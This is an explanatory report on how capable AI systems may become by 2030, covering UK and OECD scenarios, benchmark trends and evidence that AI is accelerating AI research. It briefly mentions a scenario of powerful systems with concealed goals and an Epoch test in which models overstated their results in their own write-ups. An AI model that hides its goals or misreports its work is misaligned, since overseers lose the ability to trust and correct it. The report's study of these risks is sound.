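# AI capabilities by 2030, and whether gains would continue if frontier progress slowed

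## The claim about 2030 and the terms it depends on

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then write text and code, answer questions and operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time, and a few companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, general-purpose models have gone from answering short questions to working through long tasks with little supervision. How much more they improve by 2030, and what happens if companies stop producing much better ones, matter for decisions governments are making now about jobs, public services and security.

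*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, addresses both questions in its first key finding. The Office worked on the report with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It wrote that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" than in 2026 and perform a broader range of cognitive and professional tasks. Autonomy means the ability to operate without direct human oversight. Even in scenarios where progress slows significantly, the Office wrote, capability could still rise as people find new ways to "integrate and productise" AI systems. This means connecting them to workplace data and software, and turning them into dependable products for particular uses.

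The second part of the claim is weaker than the first because it is about what "could" happen rather than what is "likely." A handful of better products built on an old model would be enough to make it true, so it is worth arguing about only if the question is how large the gains would be.

### How the Office made its scenarios

A scenario is a coherent story of a possible future, with no claim about how likely it is. The Government Office for Science built five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", its term for factors that are both very important to the future of AI and highly uncertain: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 and set a five-point scale between them. Each scenario consists of six scores and a narrative based on them.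 Take-Off, for example, has a 5 for capability and a 1 for security, and describes very powerful systems with concealed goals.

Most of this structure dates from the 2023 edition, when more than 70 experts helped the Office narrow 32 possible combinations of outcomes to five. For the new edition, the team separated labour displacement from adoption, rewrote the evidence and the narratives, and replaced one scenario. Staff from thirteen government bodies took part in workshops. The outside reviewers and advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek.

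The five scenarios fall into three trajectories, according to how capability grows compared with current trends.

| Trajectory | AI systems by 2030 | Longest tasks in fields where software can check the result | Part left to people | Scenarios and capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slowdown | Outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Work that takes an experienced human days | Step in from time to time; lead on strategy, negotiation and value judgements | Slow Burn (1), Open Frontier (1) |
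| 2. Continuation | Match an average human at most cognitive tasks | Work that takes a month or longer | Give high-level direction | Augmented Growth (3), Transformation Economy (3) |
| 3. Take-off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Any length | Direct oversight can no longer keep up | Take-Off (5) |

No row has a probability attached. The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope and asked readers not to treat its cross-scenario findings as predictions. The "likely" in the headline finding is therefore the judgement of a team that had read widely and consulted well, rather than the result of a statistical model, a poll of forecasters or a weighting of the five scenarios.

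Another difficulty with the first half of the finding is that the capability scale has no score for standing still. The Office explains in its chapter on method that scores are relative to the present, so even a 1 on capability means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The slow scenarios also let progress continue until 2028 before it weakens. Capability therefore rises in all five futures, and when the Office lists this among its recurring themes, it is partly restating its own assumptions.

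The finding may still be right. The floor reflects a judgement that a stall between 2026 and 2030 is implausible, and there may be good grounds for that judgement. But a reader who doubts it cannot use the scenarios to test it, because none of them includes a stall. People who reuse the scenarios also tend to treat the assumption as settled. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning, it took high capability as given and used only the three scenarios that score 3 or 5.

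The second half of the finding has a similar origin. In an annex comparing the two editions, the Office says that Slow Burn gives more consideration to how people might integrate existing systems and turn them into products, because it thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Since the scenario assumes gains from this work, they cannot count as a result of it, and evidence for their size has to come from elsewhere.

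### What "today" means in December 2026

The Office's "today" is the first half of 2026, and the best models have improved since. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capability index of the research group Epoch AI in December 2026. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. The company also says the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days while directing hundreds of other AI agents. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's agents are far from dependable. Citing the company's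 November figures, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

These reports fit a little awkwardly with the slow trajectory in the table, whose 2030 systems complete checkable work that takes a human days. OpenAI was already describing some work of that length in September 2026. The slow trajectory from the Government Office for Science mostly adds other improvements, with systems that fail less often than in 2026, organise teams of agents more effectively, and learn a little on the job. Better models could bring those improvements, and better software around existing models could partly bring them too. The two halves of the finding are therefore hard to separate without some account of how AI systems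 improve.

### Where capability comes from

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. More data and computing power ("compute") produced better models, and the Government Office for Science attributes most of the progress up to mid-2024 to these increases. Since then, the largest improvements have come from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining.

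Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, because the feedback is reliable and nearly unlimited. Examples include code that must pass tests and mathematics problems with known answers. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research question or advising a minister. This is one reason AI systems are well ahead of experts in some fields and unreliable in others.

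Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This made inference compute, the computing power spent running a finished model, a useful third source of capability. Models tend to give better answers when they have longer to work, even though their weights don't change.

Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same performance from less compute. The Office cites an estimate that the step-by-step reasoning methods raised the efficiency of frontier training by almost 90%, although the resulting models use more compute for each response. The remaining source is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it the right documents, runs its tools, stores its notes and checks its work. A scaffold can make up for some things that a model lacks. For example, current models do not keep learning from experience after training, but a scaffold can look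 up records of earlier work and give them to the model as a rough substitute.

If training stopped yielding better weights tomorrow, developers could still spend more on inference and write better scaffolds. The second half of the Office's finding rests on this reasoning, which is sound but needs two qualifications. First, the sources of progress depend on each other. Extra running time improves results because training taught the models how to use it, so a slowdown in training might also reduce the gains from extra running time. Second, scaffolding gains are already part of the present trend, since the Office lists "scaffolding innovations" among the causes of rapid progress in its middle trajectory. These gains would continue in a slowdown, but total progress would still be slower than before.

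### Model, system and output

Model capability is what a trained model can do with a simple prompt and basic tools. For example, if the owner of a plumbing firm pastes an overdue invoice into a chat window, a model can work out the interest and write a polite, firm reminder.

Suppose a software company connects the same model to the firm's accounts, bank feed and email. Every Monday the system looks for unpaid invoices, checks whether the money has since come in, drafts reminders to those who still owe, and records what it sent. The model's weights are the same, but the system does a job that the model in the chat window could not. This is system capability, which depends on the software, tools, memory and running time as well as on the model.

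How much the owner benefits is a separate question. Useful output here means getting paid sooner and no longer spending evenings on paperwork, minus the time it takes to read the drafts before they go out. If one reminder in thirty goes to a customer who has already paid, the owner will keep reading all of them and lose most of the time saved, even though the system performs the task well.

The Office's finding is about the middle level, the capability of systems. Its glossary defines capability as the ability to achieve a goal, and refers to the extent of "a system's ability", so a better scaffold around an old model counts as a gain in capability. Such a gain does not imply that the model has improved or that anybody is better off.

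Published measurements often blur the levels, and the term "model performance" can be misleading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures time horizons, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff combine the model with a scaffold, try the combination on a small practice set, choose a suitable scaffold, fix failures unrelated to ability, and only then run the main test. The result is reported under the model's name, but it measures the performance of the model and scaffold together.

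A product can also be less able than the model inside it. For safety reasons, Anthropic sends many of the biology and cybersecurity questions that users ask Fable 5.2 to older, weaker models. Six months earlier, the company had released one model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which differed only in the limits on what Fable's users could do, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Someone comparing the two from outside would have measured a difference in system capability even though the model capability was the same.

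AI systems that score well on benchmarks can still fall far short on real work. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to METR, such a gap is to be expected because its test tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs depend on unwritten context and on dealing with other people. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own research work. This multiple is rough because he had to convert one index into another, but even a much smaller multiple would matter to anyone who plans from benchmark charts.

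### What counts as productisation

The Government Office for Science does not define "productise" in its glossary, and the second half of its finding means little without a definition. Its use of the term elsewhere gives some guidance. In Slow Burn, developers turn to "productising existing models over pure software advancements". The annex on the two editions also links productisation to how easily firms can fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify.

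Work that leaves the model's weights unchanged falls inside the boundary. In the plumbing firm, this includes the link to the accounts, the Monday schedule, the stored record of past letters, a second pass in which the model checks its own draft, and the decision to let it run longer on difficult cases. Light fine-tuning also falls inside the boundary. For example, a software company might briefly train the model on a few thousand correctly matched payments and invoices. This changes the weights slightly, but it adapts an existing ability to one use and costs very little compared with the original training.

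Productisation does not include new frontier training runs. Pretraining a model from scratch is clearly excluded. A long and expensive round of reinforcement learning on an older pretrained model is harder to classify, because a company might describe it as getting more out of what it already has. It is better to count this as frontier progress. Post-training has lately brought the largest improvements in performance, so if all of it counted as productisation, much of the frontier's recent advance would too, and the Office's second claim would be true almost by definition. The practical test is how broadly the training improves the model. Fine-tuning on invoices makes a model better with invoices, while a large reinforcement learning run makes it better at many unrelated things, and the developer will usually sell the result as a new model.

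When a company swaps a newer model into an existing product, customers see a product update, but under the same boundary the gain counts as frontier progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how big such a gain can be. In this pilot, METR's researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and was a first trial of the method. Because the newer model produced the gain in output, the result supports the view that frontier progress is useful, but it doesn't show how much people could have got from Opus 4.6 with better tools around it. To measure that, an experimenter would have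 to keep the old model and change everything else.

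## The view that rapid progress continues or speeds up

The simplest argument for much more capable AI in 2030 is that the factors driving recent progress are still growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, sets out this argument in detail. Evidence has since appeared for the stronger claim that AI systems may now do so much of the work in AI research that progress has sped up. Steady growth would be enough to make the Government Office for Science right about autonomy by 2030, but if progress is speeding up, most of its scenarios are too slow.

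### Extrapolating from compute and benchmarks

Epoch AI's forecast depends on the premise that compute drives progress. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch saw no compelling reason to expect that limits on money, chips, power or data would end that growth before 2030. Even fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 1,024 in five years. This fits Epoch's projection that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025.

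One objection is that new ideas matter as much as compute. For example, models that reason step by step improved suddenly because developers found a better way to train them. Epoch replied that this kind of training didn't work until models were large enough, and that it works better with more compute. But it accepted that nobody can reliably predict such breakthroughs from earlier trends.

Epoch used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to predict abilities from compute. It chose some on which models had already made progress and extended the trend in the best scores. Once scores on a task begin to rise with scale, they usually keep rising fairly predictably. The method cannot forecast progress on tasks where models have made none, so Epoch called its forecast a minimal baseline. It did not try to predict when AI would match a skilled human at every cognitive task.

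| Field | Tests that Epoch used | What Epoch expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixing real faults in published code; research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours | AI fixes faults, adds features and solves difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own |
| Mathematics | School competition problems; problems up to expert level with answers that are easy to check | AI works as a research assistant and fills in the details of proof sketches |
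| Molecular biology | Predicting how small molecules bind to proteins; questions about laboratory protocols | AI answers open-ended protocol questions and solves the existing binding tests; predicting how any two proteins interact takes longer |
| Weather | Forecasts from hours to weeks ahead | AI improves on its existing forecasts, with rare events as one of the next challenges |

Epoch AI expected comparatively modest benefits. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, its summary of the report, predicted that many sciences would have assistants comparable to the coding assistants of 2025, and that these would eventually raise productivity by 10–20% within the tasks they help with. Epoch based this range on software engineering, where six of seven studies had found gains of 20–70%. The seventh, which arguably had the most careful method, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%.

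AI progress in mathematics has already gone well past the forecast. In 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, but the proof is computer-checked. That month, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Epoch had extrapolated. The best score on that tier in July 2025 was about 5%.

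AI systems can also do much of what Epoch expected in software, though not reliably. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's models succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's agents still failed most complex coding tasks involving inference software in November. Drug development is moving at the pace Epoch described, because clinical trials take years however good the models are. Epoch expected few, if any, drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

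Epoch had worried that its forecasts might be too aggressive, because benchmarks can be unrepresentative and developers can tune models to them. Hong's tests on Epoch's own tasks showed that benchmarks still overstate how useful models are at work. But the forecast was too cautious about the abilities themselves, at least in mathematics. Epoch had also said that automating AI research could break the trend, though it wrote that there was "no particular reason" to expect faster algorithmic progress. A year later, there was reason to take the possibility of such a speedup seriously.

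### How AI research could speed itself up

An AI company can give each new model to its own researchers. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, so the researchers can test more ideas in a month. Some of those ideas let the company get more capability from the same training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's term for them, "compute multipliers". Multiplying them by the actual training compute gives "effective compute", her measure of overall capability. With these improvements, the next model is better or arrives sooner, and the researchers then have a stronger assistant.

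Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as before 2025, and that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of it. The company also has each new model make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the then-unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

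Better AI assistants do not guarantee that progress keeps speeding up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the next improvement takes 50% more research than the last one of the same size. It will still take less time if the new model raises the company's research output by more than 50%, and progress will keep accelerating as long as this pattern continues. If the new model raises output by less than 50%, the next improvement will take longer, and the speedup from better assistants will fade. Progress would then depend mainly on how quickly the company adds staff and compute.

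Making researchers 50% faster would not raise research output by 50%, because they also need compute to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In it, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If research compute stays fixed, labour has to rise about 2.1 times to make progress 50% faster. A company that buys more compute needs less help from AI to reach the same rate.

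Cotra used similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping if it has doubled the pace of progress at a company. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If software had provided half of earlier progress, it would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra settled on a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

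She then assumed that labour and research compute matter equally, so labour would have to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Because improvements become harder to find as progress speeds up, she raised her guess to about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

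Other estimates are much lower. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the eightfold rise in code implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that eightfold was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an earlier article, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. These differences matter a great deal because, in Greenblatt's model with research compute fixed, doubling labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, while a tenfold rise makes it about 3.5 times as fast.

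### What METR measured

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 tested one step of the loop, from a better model to faster research. If the 1.8-times speed-up applied to all of a company's research labour, then under Greenblatt's model software would progress about 1.4 times as fast with research compute fixed. The loop would then speed up as long as the next improvement was less than about 40% harder to find than the last.

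That is a lot to conclude from one task, especially an unusually suitable one. Participants could check whether a script ran faster by timing it, so they did not have to decide which question was worth asking or whether a result meant anything. METR also counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the result is weak evidence about projects that spend most of their time waiting for large experiments to finish.

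METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the whole loop more closely than any outsider had before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

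METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

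METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from public models alone could reflect a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, but only Anthropic and METR have seen how those models perform.

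Data from a second company, OpenAI, also suggest that progress has sped up. In November 2026, METR discussed new OpenAI figures on how well the company's models predict text during pretraining. The models' errors have fallen several times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. These figures alone do not show that AI assistance caused the speedup.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

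METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from these figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

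Tadepalli thinks METR's 80% is too high because some of it should be credited to the compute that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the compute used to train the final model. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and the extra productivity and compute both speed up progress. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. Greenblatt's model roughly explains why. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the additional software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

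If much of the acceleration needs more research compute, the loop cannot run on software alone, and a shortage of chips or money would slow it. That would be true even if AI deserves credit for the compute already bought, on the grounds that the company bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli also concludes that rules restricting research compute would have more effect than METR's figure suggests.

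Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, and Mowshowitz says they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. It wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

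Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although the company described it more cautiously in public. In August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

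Both estimates use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Still, METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it reached its conclusion after seeing far more than it could publish. A real acceleration at Anthropic is more likely than not, but its size and how much of it is due to AI are much less certain.

### Can AI do the research itself?

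In two studies, AI systems had to do more of the research themselves, and they did poorly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

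Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the failure resembles the one Epoch found, in that the agents could build and run experiments but did not produce research that experts would accept.

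People who believe that research is accelerating reasonably reply that the loop does not require AI to do research alone. A researcher can choose the question, let agents do the engineering, throw away the bad results, and still finish much sooner. METR's findings are consistent with this. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It still estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

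Another reply is that outside tests understate what the companies can do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger unreleased models and run them with vastly more compute than outsiders can afford. That makes the results from Epoch and Kirgis a weaker guide to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. But nobody has shown that more compute would fix poor judgement about which ideas are promising, and a company that runs thousands of agents also has to check their write-ups.

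The work that AI cannot help with also limits the speed-up. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time choosing questions and judging results, and AI cannot help with this. Even if AI did everything else instantly, they would work at most five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with enough of the judgement that the part it cannot speed up takes less than a tenth of the original time. The results from Epoch and Kirgis make that hard to believe for the models they tested. A speed-up of two to five times, together with more compute for experiments, seems to explain METR's findings better than Cotra's tenfold speed-up.

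Such a speed-up would still be large, and it could grow if AI systems get better at judgement. Anthropic's progress during 2027 should help show whether the loop is getting stronger. If it is, the pace should rise well above twice the old rate without a matching increase in research compute. If the pace stays at about double, AI's help and the extra compute are only just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

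## The view that frontier progress slows or stalls

Even people who expect progress to accelerate accept that improvements get harder to find, but they expect AI assistants and extra compute to make up for it. People who expect a slowdown think these will not be enough for long. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out the reasons in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They described four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and concluded that the evidence ruled out none of them. Unlike the UK scenarios, these include a stall.

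The paper draws on evidence up to October 2025 and on interviews with nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The AI abilities these experts expected by 2030 matched the slowed and continuing scenarios. Some also thought a stall was plausible, and the experts generally had little confidence in their predictions.

### Why new models might improve less

Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A model trained this way on mathematics may get better at mathematics but not at much else. Hobbs and colleagues cited evidence that gains from such training carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining. If so, developers would need new training tasks for each kind of work, including work whose results are hard to check.

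*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the skill that pretraining teaches. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An optimist can conclude that developers don't need better pretraining to make much better models, though a sceptic can reply that reinforcement learning should help most on questions with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks.

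Some of the gain may also have been a one-off. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning for reasoning, so they could increase the compute for it about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expected this compute to catch up with total training compute around 2026, after which it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Progress should then have been slower in 2026 than in 2025. It sped up instead, so either the limit has not yet taken effect or other improvements have outweighed it.

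A more basic objection is that models mostly memorise their training data and fill in the gaps between examples. Their enormous knowledge would then hide weak reasoning, and they would stop improving on problems unlike any they had seen. Research on models' internals gives some evidence against this, because models appear to form abstract concepts and use them to make predictions. The new proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence, since no model could have memorised a proof that nobody had written. But these proofs are in mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so they don't show that the same reasoning carries over to work that is harder to check.

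Researchers may also be running out of easy discoveries. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. One invention, the transformer design that made modern language models possible, accounted for more than a tenth of that efficiency gain. Another discovery of that size is not guaranteed. But most of the gain came from many other improvements, which are less likely to run out all at once. If easy improvements are limited, AI research assistants will help companies find them faster and so use them up sooner.

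Continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills through experience, may remain unsolved, and the current substitutes all have drawbacks. A scaffold can store notes for the model, but notes hold facts better than skills. Developers can put more text in front of the model, and by 2025 some models could take in the equivalent of eight novels at once. But the model may overlook the relevant passage, and it loses the text when the session ends. Developers can also train the model further on new data, but people usually have to start and direct that training. Hobbs and colleagues thought better versions of these substitutes might come reasonably close to continual learning. If they don't, AI systems may keep failing at long jobs that people learn as they go.

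Investors could make any technical slowdown worse. According to Hobbs and colleagues, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If a much more expensive model is only slightly better, or customers don't care about the difference, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long-running study of AI whose November 2026 edition warned that scaling was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way".

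### The apparent slowdown of 2025

Many of these arguments seemed to fit events in 2025. That February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it marketed as its largest model. Accounts from people involved in its development suggested that the extra size, data and compute had helped less than before. Users of LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, did not prefer it to an updated version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was probably much smaller, and OpenAI charged a fifteenth as much for its output. GPT-5 came out in August, and LMArena's users did not prefer it to the older models either.

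GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on tests of technical skill. It scored 99.6% on a competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, and 86% on expert-level science questions, compared with 70%. It could complete coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes with an 80% success rate, compared with two-minute tasks for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had also improved on a range of benchmarks.

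Hobbs and colleagues suggested that users might not have noticed because many disliked GPT-5's reserved tone after the warmer GPT-4o, and because most people do not ask a chatbot to solve competition mathematics. GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models were still better, because OpenAI did not reveal how much compute it had used. Judging by the model's low price, the company may have aimed for efficiency instead of size.

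Some people who follow AI closely also took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) shared METR's estimate that the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, up from the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes. At 80% success, the time horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One reader replied that GPT-5 would probably be the year's biggest release, and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% time horizon by December. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of accelerating progress, had implied an increase of about that size.

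GPT-5 did not mark the start of a slowdown, and anyone who planned for one because of it would have been wrong within six months. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's, although its 80% time horizon of 27 minutes was hardly better than GPT-5's. By February 2026, the best models had reached about 12 hours at 50% success, according to figures that the Government Office for Science used.

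### The OECD's stalled and slowed cases

Hobbs and colleagues compared a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for passengers. Hobbs and colleagues compared a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found many between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer as they exhausted what the existing methods could easily produce.

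These comparisons show what a stall or slowdown might look like, but they don't make either more likely. The same paper compares continued progress to the steady improvement of computer chips, and accelerating progress to the falling cost of DNA sequencing. The airliner and antibiotic cases do illustrate two possible causes of a slowdown. A physical limit held back airliners, whereas antibiotic researchers had used up the easy results of particular methods, and a new method could have started another run of discoveries. Most technical arguments about AI are closer to the antibiotic case because they concern the limits of current training methods.

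For each scenario, the paper also estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues started from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In the stalled case, the length doubles once more, to just over four and a half hours, and then stops growing. They list this as 4 hours.

In the slowed case, the length keeps growing, but each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If the first takes seven months, the second takes about nine and the third nearly twelve. Fewer than five doublings happen before mid-2030, compared with about eight at a constant pace, which brings the length to 2 days. Hobbs and colleagues described the exact projections as illustrative. They did the same calculation for six other kinds of task.

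| Kind of task | Length in 2025 | 2030, stalled | 2030, slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 2 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| PhD-level science questions | 12 hours | 1 day | More than a month |
| Driving without human intervention | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
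| Finding the way around real websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

A day in the table means 24 hours. Hobbs and colleagues treat a month as 43,830 minutes, a little over 30 full days, and their other figures fit the same convention. The slowed figure of two days for software therefore means 48 hours of expert work, or six eight-hour working days. Reading it as two ordinary working days would give 16 hours, a third of the actual figure.

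### How the figures compare with events

The software figure for the stalled case was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, but it was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which roughly halved the ratio of the upper limit to the central estimate. The later result of about 12 hours was far enough above 4 hours to leave little doubt that the figure had been exceeded.

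Late-2026 models are also close to the slowed figure of 48 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would pass 48 hours about a month later, more than three years ahead of schedule.

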